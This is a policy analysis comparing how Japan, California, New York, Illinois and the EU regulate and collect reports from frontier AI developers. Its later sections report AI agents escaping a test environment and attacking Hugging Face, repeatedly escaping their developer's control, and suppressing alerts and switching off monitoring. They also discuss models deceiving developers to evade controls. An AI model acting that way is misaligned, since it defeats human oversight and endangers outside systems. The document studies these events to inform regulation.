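*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024) justified its proposed law with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the international agreements on AI offers a service in Japan based on its own frontier model, and the Japanese government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, an American company shares information with Japan voluntarily, but when something goes wrong, it deals first with the American and European authorities, which can legally demand details. Japan then gets less information, and gets it later, while the harm spreads.

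The government would have designated developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". A foundation model is a general model that other companies can build products on. The drafters suggested measuring scale by the number of parameters or the training data, but did not choose a threshold. They also left open whether developers should notify the government first, as platforms do, or officials should investigate and designate them on their own initiative. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) explains that the drafters did not mean to cover small models or start-ups.

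A designated developer would have had to set up arrangements for seven things:

1. Testing its models' safety, with its own staff and outsiders, in especially risky areas. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
2. Sharing information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Investing in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights.
4. Having third parties find and report vulnerabilities.
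5. Telling users when generative AI is in use.
6. Publishing what its AI can and cannot do.
7. Promoting research on the risks AI poses to society.

The drafters took the list from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the American government in 2023. They left out only the eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. Several of the companies most likely to be designated had therefore already promised to do all seven things, and the draft would have required them to report to Japan on how they were keeping those promises.

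The law would have stated the seven duties in general terms. Each developer, or an industry body, would then have written and published the detailed standards, such as how often to run red-team tests and how strong security should be. The drafters pointed to the EU's AI Act, under which standards bodies turn general requirements into technical ones. They asked whether other interested groups should help write the standards and whether private bodies should certify developers. They did not say that the government could reject a weak standard.

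This is a serious gap because most of the seven duties concern activities rather than results. A developer that spends any money on protecting its weights has invested in cybersecurity. If a developer tests a model, finds that it can help make a biological weapon and releases it anyway, it has still done its testing. Unless the industry's standards required a particular response to a bad result, that developer could report full compliance.

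Developers would have reported regularly to the government or a third party such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that studies how to evaluate AI. The draft does not specify how often. The government would have reviewed the reports, consulted interested groups if it wished, published its evaluation and, in some cases, asked for corrections. The drafters had not decided whether the public should see the reports.

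### How the draft compares with the platform law

The drafters cited the Platform Transparency Act on one of their 19 slides as a reference for co-regulation, crediting METI's summary of it. They don't say which features they took from the Act, and they also drew on American and European rules, but their proposal has the same sequence of designation, self-chosen measures, regular report and published review.

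| | Platform Transparency Act | 2024 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Platforms above a sales threshold | Developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose, threshold undecided |
| Duties | Binding disclosures, plus measures the platform chooses | Seven required arrangements |
| Who writes the details | The platform, with METI's guidelines | The developer or an industry body |
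| Report | Yearly, to METI | Regular, to the government or a third party such as AISI |
| Review | METI publishes an evaluation | The government publishes an evaluation |
| Inspection | Only for decisions on designation, recommendations and orders | Also after an incident or a breach of duty |
| Penalties | Small criminal fines | Administrative fines and criminal penalties, amounts undecided |
| Outside enforcer | JFTC | None named |

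The draft by 殿村 and colleagues is stricter about inspection, because it would have let officials demand information and inspect a developer after an incident. Officials could also have imposed administrative fines, which, unlike the platform law's fines, don't normally require a prosecutor.

It is unclear how much stricter the penalties would have been, because two of the slides differ. The enforcement slide proposes penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order, while the summary slide proposes them for breaching "duties" or orders, which could include the seven arrangements. A developer that truthfully reported having arranged no outside testing could be fined at once under the summary slide's wording, but under the enforcement slide's wording it would face no penalty unless it then defied an order to arrange some.

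The draft gives outsiders a smaller role than the platform law gives sellers. It lets the government consult interested groups and requires developers to work with people who find vulnerabilities, but it gives users and developers' employees no protected channel for complaining to the government.

It also names no outside enforcer comparable to the JFTC. The government would have designated, reviewed and inspected developers, and imposed or sought the penalties. Because the duties and penalties would be in the same statute, there would be no need to find an agency with a law to apply. But developers would be reporting to the authority that could punish them, unless AISI received the reports and stayed separate from enforcement.

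The LDP's project team supported the idea two months later in its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024). The team kept voluntary guidelines as the basis of Japan's policy but asked the government to draw on the draft for a minimum legal framework covering models with extremely large risks.

### Why Parliament passed a lighter law

The government gave the question to a new study group, which met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to an overview by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会. The attendance list in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) shows that three of the draft's five authors took part, two on the study group and one on the AI Strategic Council above it.

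The draft *Interim Report* of the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group nevertheless recommended neither designation nor regular reports. It accepted that penalties make rules effective, but argued that rules with penalties can hold back the field and take longer to change than guidelines, because officials need time to define exactly what is forbidden. It added that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hesitate to develop even products it doesn't prohibit. It therefore concluded that the government should rely on existing laws and companies' own efforts, and regulate only where "voluntary efforts by business operators cannot be expected".

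Japan's slow adoption of AI supported this argument. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要* put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67 billion in the United States. Only 9 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 46 percent in the United States. But the same document also contained evidence for the other side. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13 percent thought people could use it safely under current rules.

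The concern that regulation would make companies hesitant is a good argument against a broad law but a weak one against the 2024 draft. The draft would have applied only to developers the government designated, so other companies, including start-ups, would have known that it did not cover them.

The study group had a better argument about thresholds, since developers had begun to build highly capable models that did not depend on scale. The two bodies also treated weapons and cyberattacks as national security matters for the responsible ministries to consider further, which left open how to deal with two of the main catastrophic risks.

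They did want a law for one purpose, which was to give the government a legal basis for requesting information from companies, including foreign ones, because it could not investigate AI or respond to a serious accident without that information.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later. The official summary from the Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, states that businesses "must cooperate" with government measures. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes a weaker duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The difference has little practical effect because the Act contains no fines or other penalties.

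Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. FPF notes Japanese press reports that officials would probably be able to name companies in serious cases, and thinks the damage to their reputations could be a strong deterrent in Japan. Unlike the platform law, the Act does not require developers to report every year or the government to publish an evaluation.

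The Cabinet's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (December 2025), which the Act required, kept to this approach. It encourages voluntary efforts by companies and studies under Article 16, and contains no reporting duty. Its main practical step on safety is to double AISI's staff immediately, with Britain's institute of about 200 people as the benchmark. Japan would need those specialists however it obtained information from developers.

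### Voluntary reports to the OECD

Developers could meanwhile report on their safety work through an international scheme that Japan helped to start. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Each country could choose whether to enforce the code by law, and Japan chose to issue guidelines instead.

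The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers volunteer to take part rather than being designated. They answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how developers identify and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and pay for safety research.

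Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten. The OECD reviewed these reports in September 2025 and found that developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods, including attacks on their own models, to identify risks. The large technology companies were generally more advanced, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. Few of the other organisations used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content.

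A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare developers, and companies may copy one another's better practices. But the OECD's review describes what the companies wrote about themselves, and the OECD can't inspect a developer or order it to correct an answer. A developer with poor safeguards can also decline to take part. Rakuten has to report to METI on its online mall, but it could choose whether to report on its AI.

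### The return of penalties in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had become less satisfied with voluntary cooperation. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published in May, asked the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for "bad-faith operators" that ignore requests under Article 16. It also warned against the second scenario from the 2024 draft, in which Japan has less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China. It cited new reasons for urgency, including Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software.

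The party also revived the idea of safety reports, but it only wanted the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. It described the 2024 draft as the foundation of the AI Promotion Act. This overstates the draft's influence, since the Act left out designation, the seven duties, regular reports and penalties.

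In August, a government panel broadly approved a code asking AI companies to disclose their training data and how they collect it. The code is not binding, despite the Jiji Press headline *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*. A company can either follow it or explain publicly why it won't. The code is meant to protect copyright and other intellectual property, and doesn't deal with catastrophic risks.

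A Cabinet Office working group began revising the Act itself on 28 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) describes the outline the group produced three weeks later. The working group stated that some companies had refused to cooperate with a government investigation under Article 16. It did not name the companies or say what officials had asked them. The study group had wanted regulation only where voluntary efforts could not be expected, and the refusals were evidence of such a case.

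The outline covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of such AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government demands for information. The government could recommend changes and then order them. The outline would also give AISI a larger role.

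The working group opposed penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI. It wanted only "indirect" penalties, for companies that don't comply when the government demands a report or calls for safety measures. A provider with poor safeguards would therefore break the law but face no penalty until it ignored such a demand or call.

A government panel turned this into the outline of a bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws mostly on other press reports, adds that providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and tell the government when they detect serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The government would put the technical details in guidelines so that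 it could update them as models change.

Several important points remain undecided:

- The size of the fines. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum of 100 million yen, which is 100 times the highest fine in the platform law, but the official text gives no figure.
- The deadline for reporting an incident. The panel mentions the 15 days that California usually allows and the 72 hours in New York's law as reference points.
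- Inspections. The panel wants to examine whether officials need the power to enter a company's premises and, if so, how to limit it and protect trade secrets.

The government plans to consult the public and submit the bill to Parliament in 2027. According to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Shiozaki Akihisa, the vice-minister responsible, said the rules were meant to ensure the state could get enough information about AI when necessary or in an emergency.

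The 2026 proposal would let officials follow a recommendation about safety measures with an order and a penalty. In this respect it is stronger than the platform law, which lets METI do so only for binding disclosures. But press accounts of both outlines mention no yearly report or published evaluation, and these have produced most of the results under the platform law.

### Who would be covered, and what officials would learn

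The working group proposed two tests for which developers to cover, one based on what the AI can do and the other on how widely people in Japan use it, but set no numerical threshold for either. Foreign companies would be covered if enough people in Japan used their services. A company that only builds another developer's model into its own product would probably not have the full duties, since the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

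A test of ability could cover a company like the invented laboratory Birchmoor, which built a dangerous model with little computation. But Infobae reports that the government may use training computation to measure performance, in which case Birchmoor would probably be exempt again. Corvane, which gives away its weights, is also a difficult case because the proposed duties fall on providers of AI services. Thousands of people in Japan could run Corvane's model on their own computers without using any service of Corvane's. A developer that uses its most capable model only internally also provides no service with it, so the law might not apply until the developer releases the model.

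The working group heard from six companies on 11 November, and the views of three can be read publicly. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also proposed that a report under the Hiroshima process should count towards any legal duty. Google opposed duties that would apply before release, and wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand no more information than it needed and to apply the rules equally to foreign providers.

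Anthropic's proposal on the Hiroshima reports would save developers from describing the same safeguards to several governments. The proposal would be reasonable if Japan could also ask follow-up questions and penalise false answers. Without those powers, the government would accept a voluntary questionnaire as proof of compliance.

Google's proposal would make the reports much less useful for preventing a catastrophe. If a model helped someone plan an attack on a power grid and the police stopped the attack in time, the developer would have nothing to report. The panel's outline is better on this point because it also covers concrete risks of serious harm, though the provider would presumably be the first to judge whether a risk is concrete.

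A regular report would leave less to that judgement. Suppose a developer's tests in March show that a new model can guide a beginner through most of the steps of making a pathogen. The developer adds a filter, decides that the remaining risk is small and releases the model in April. Under the 2026 proposal it might never mention the test, because nothing has happened and it believes its filter works. Officials could demand the results, but they would first have to suspect there was something to ask about. If a report were due every six months, officials could require every developer to list such tests and explain why it considered its safeguards sufficient. AISI could then decide which explanations to check.

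## What frontier developers must report in California, New York and the European Union

Under California's SB 53, since January 2026, a large frontier developer whose tests show that a new model could help a beginner make a pathogen must publish a summary of the result by the day of release. The law ties some reports to events, such as a release or an accident, and others to a regular schedule, as Japan's platform law does.

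### The duties in SB 53

The table follows the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

| Report | Who must make it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Always online, with a review at least once a year | The public |
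| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | OES |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | OES |
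| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk | The police or another suitable authority |

SB 53 requires the safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects.

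A small developer's transparency report need only give the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Corvane, the invented laboratory with a very large model and modest revenue, would therefore not have to tell the public whether its model can help make a weapon. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

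SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. California is stricter on this point than Japan, where Amazon withheld two business figures from its public summary without giving a reason. But METI did receive Amazon's figures, while SB 53 doesn't require developers to send OES the unredacted text.

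A model needs a transparency report only once outsiders can use it, and access given mainly for development or testing doesn't count. The summaries due every three months are meant to cover models that a developer uses only internally. They are confidential, exempt from the state's public records law and open only to officials who need to know. The developer may write to OES to set a different "reasonable" interval, but the law doesn't define "reasonable".

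SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

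The first definition would therefore not require a developer to report the theft of model weights, even those of the world's most capable model, until someone was hurt. Only the fourth definition can apply before any harm occurs, and the developer is the first to judge whether it applies.

Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found more gaps. Developers don't have to report near misses. Related incidents that are each too small to report don't count together as one reportable incident. And there is no way to treat an incident as more urgent when its harm would be irreversible.

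The deadlines also start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time. If it takes six weeks to notice an incident, it can report eight weeks after the event and still be on time.

### A framework the developer writes and must then follow

California's SB 53 most resembles Japan's Platform Transparency Act in letting companies choose their own safeguards. But the Japanese law has no fine for inadequate measures, whereas under SB 53 a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not complying with its own framework.

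This gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose Aldwick, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, says in its framework that two outside laboratories will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If Aldwick releases a model that only one laboratory has tested, the company breaks the law. A competitor that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" could legally release the same model with no outside tests.

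A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new version and tell the public a few weeks later. SB 53 would still limit what it could say during those weeks, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

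Publication should discourage the vaguest promises, since customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks. But the law doesn't require California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) or any other agency to assess the frameworks, question developers about them or publish an opinion. OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may review reports from the public. From January 2027, it must also send the governor and the legislature a yearly incident report that names no companies.

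California has left out the published evaluation, which led to many of the improvements in Japan. An AI developer in California whose framework has little substance may receive no response from the state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq, it copies SB 53's framework and transparency report requirements almost word for word. It also defines critical safety incidents in nearly the same way.

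The main change in New York is the deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A developer that investigates for two weeks before calling something an incident could miss this deadline while still meeting California's.

The reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. This office can issue regulations, including new reporting duties and requirements to provide information after an incident, so New York could fill some gaps without new legislation. The office may also share developers' summaries of internal risk with the state's Attorney General. SB 53 lets OES share incident reports but has no similar provision for the internal summaries, and it requires OES to restrict access to them.

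Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that the Act takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and a yearly outside audit start in January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who enforces the Act. The agency can charge large developers fees to pay for its work under the Act.

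The three laws are similar enough for a developer to comply with all of them using one set of documents. At least one developer has released a governance framework designed to match all three (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). OpenAI has endorsed the common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also focus on publishing safety frameworks (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

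### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to do so. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

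A developer that signs must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. In some cases it can send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 working days. The report must:

- describe the model, how the developer trained it and how it is supposed to behave
- explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and under what conditions that would stop being true
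- document the tests and safeguards, with random samples of what testers put into the model and what came out
- include reports by outside evaluators, or explain why there are none.

The second item is the most useful addition to California's list. SB 53 requires a summary of what the developer did, but a developer that signed the Code must argue that it did enough and state in advance what would prove it wrong. If Aldwick writes that a model is safe to release because it can't work unsupervised for more than an hour, the AI Office can challenge that claim when someone gets the model to work unsupervised for a day.

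The developer must update the report when it has reason to think that the report's argument no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The AI Office receives the report without the redactions that California allows, except where national security law requires them. The developer only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risk.

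The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

The table compares the four systems.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
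|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives incident reports | OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
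| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or 15 million euros if higher |

For Aldwick, 3 percent of revenue would be 600 million dollars. California's maximum penalty for one violation is a million dollars, which the company earns in less than half an hour. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

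It is unclear whether the Commission will use these powers. According to the policy analyst Anton Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues, the EU has repeatedly delayed putting the AI Act into practice, and enforcing it against frontier developers would be politically fragile. The power to fine them is also only a few months old.

### The first year in California

The first public allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

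OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined a high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

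The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped worldwide rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he didn't find the framework ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, the dispute exposes a weakness in the law. A developer's interpretation of its own framework stands as long as nobody brings a case. OpenAI wrote the rule, found it unclear when it had to apply it, and published its interpretation on the day it relied on it. A court might not accept that interpretation. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework.

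The Midas Project could make the allegation only because SB 53 makes developers publish both the framework and the safety report. It compared them and found what looked like a contradiction. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, still thought the law required very little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

A much more serious event followed in July, while OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack days later from Hugging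 Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company, yet the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This follows from the law's definitions, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth definition, on deceiving the developer, comes closest, but it requires proof that catastrophic risk had materially increased. New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, because that state's definitions are nearly the same as California's. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it covers an experimental model.

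A less clear-cut case came in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If they did so by deceiving the company, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to OES within 15 days. The public cannot find out whether it did, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

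Opinions of SB 53 are mixed after its first year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report with twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, calls the law a critical first step. The report says that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined the government or the companies it regulates, one at OES and others at Anthropic and OpenAI.

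California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. The Attorney General can demand evidence, but only in an investigation.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By early October, the governor had signed two more bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

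### California's lawsuit and the conditions for a useful referral

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The lawsuit relies on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances (conduct that harms a whole community). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing endangered anyone with an internet-connected computer. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

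The Amazon case in Japan suggested that referral works if a law already bans the conduct, the enforcer has the skills and powers to investigate it, and the harm is reversible or not urgent. California only partly meets the first condition. SB 53 prohibits developers from failing to file required reports, making false statements or breaching their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can enforce those prohibitions. But it does not ban inadequate safeguards, so OES would have no violation to refer if a developer's framework permitted weak controls.

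The older laws may cover such conduct. They also let a court order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties against developers. That probably helps explain why the state used them despite their smaller fines. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), while the maximum under SB 53 is 400 times as much. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices and the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If those policies were in its published framework, failing to follow them would also violate SB 53.

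A court will have to decide whether laws written long before AI agents existed apply to a failed test environment. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) did not doubt that the Antimonopoly Act applied, and the JFTC had already used it against Amazon.

On the second condition, Bonta has legal powers, but they have produced little so far. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, ten weeks after the company announced the attack. The complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", plus blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state still doesn't know the full extent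 of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office and published detailed technical reports.

Like the JFTC, Bonta asked the public for information, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The JFTC could expect replies from thousands of sellers who knew what price they had to match, but far fewer people know what happened inside OpenAI's test environment, and most of them work at OpenAI.

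The third condition is the hardest to meet. The attack lasted less than three days, and the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack. This time the victim could repair its systems. If the state asks and can show the danger, a court could order OpenAI to change its testing before the case ends, but that would only help against the next attack.

There was also no real referral. SB 53 allows OES to pass incident reports to other agencies but doesn't require it to, whereas Article 13 requires METI to do so in serious cases. If the attack fell below the threshold, as the state maintains, OES had no right to a report. Bonta opened his investigation after OpenAI itself had announced the attack.

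### One developer's year and a yearly report

The table sets the events at OpenAI in 2026 against Japan's calendar, in which the reporting year ends in March.

| Event at OpenAI in 2026 | Report required by SB 53 | Yearly report | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Public, by the day of release | May 2026 | January 2027 |
| June: agents reach non-public data on Australian government websites | Probably none | May 2027 | About January 2028 |
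| July: agents attack Hugging Face | None, according to the state | May 2027 | About January 2028 |
| October: discloses that agents could switch off monitoring | Only if it met the fourth definition | May 2027 | About January 2028 |

Under the yearly system, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been on sale for almost four months before a report on it was due, and for 11 months before the evaluation was published. The evaluation would also have addressed an outdated question. In February, OpenAI's case for releasing the model rested on its lack of long-range autonomy. By July, experimental OpenAI models had run a coordinated attack for two and a half days without human direction. An official opinion on whether February's autonomy tests were good enough would have come out six months after that attack.

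SB 53 is better for model releases. The Midas Project made its allegation within days because the safety report came out with the model.

Yearly reporting would have been very slow for the other three events, and official conclusions on the Hugging Face attack would have come about 18 months after it happened. But a yearly report might have included these events. METI requires companies to report on all their complaints, however small, and a similar law for AI could require a count of every time a developer lost control of a model. Officials would then have received OpenAI's count of more than 80 such events in a routine report. Under SB 53, each of those events could be too minor to report, and the state learned the total only after opening an investigation.

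A regular count would depend on how each developer defined "losing control", just as the complaint counts at Rakuten and LY Corporation depended on each company's definitions. The count wouldn't have to be yearly, since SB 53 already requires large developers to send OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use about every three months. But those summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk, so a developer can leave out an escape from a test environment if it regards the escape as a minor fault.

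## Why outsiders see less of a frontier developer's failings

When a model escapes from a test environment and harms nobody, no customer has a reason to complain. On an online shopping mall, by contrast, most of the mistakes that concern METI affect a seller, who usually finds out quickly and may lose money. Some of these sellers contact METI's consultation desk, and this helped METI see that the complaint counts at Rakuten and LY Corporation were too low.

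### Who is in a position to notice

The table compares typical failings on a mall with those at a frontier developer. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

| Failing | Who can notice it without the company's help |
|---|---|
| A mall closes a seller's account without good reason | The seller, at once |
| A mall raises a fee without notice | Every seller who pays it |
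| A mall pushes a product down its search results | The seller, who sees the new position but not the cause |
| A released model gives dangerous advice | Anyone who asks it the right question |
| A new model does badly in a safety test | Nobody, until outsiders can use the model and repeat the test |
| A developer protects its weights poorly | Nobody, unless a thief gets in |
| A near miss happens during testing | Nobody, unless the model reaches someone else's systems |
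| A model used inside the company damages its safety research | Nobody |

A seller can notice a higher fee on a bill without any technical skill. At a frontier developer, most of the people who could report a bad test result or a near miss work for the company. An employee who goes to a regulator risks their career, has usually promised to keep the company's secrets, and may own some of its shares. Sellers also fear retaliation, but there are far more of them, and each one affected has personally lost something.

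Outsiders know least about internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the computer systems this work depends on. The definition includes models that customers can also use, because a public model may do sensitive work inside the company. If an internally deployed model pursued aims its developer never intended, it could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or corrupt the training data of later models.

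SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to report something about internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what. They propose questions on four subjects, and the table gives some of these questions.

| Subject | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How much better are the internal models than the public ones, for example at hacking? What share of the company's internal computing do they use? |
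| Use | Which tasks do they do? Do they work without human direction for seconds, hours or days? |
| Safeguards | What monitors them? Has the company tested whether a model can fool the monitors? |
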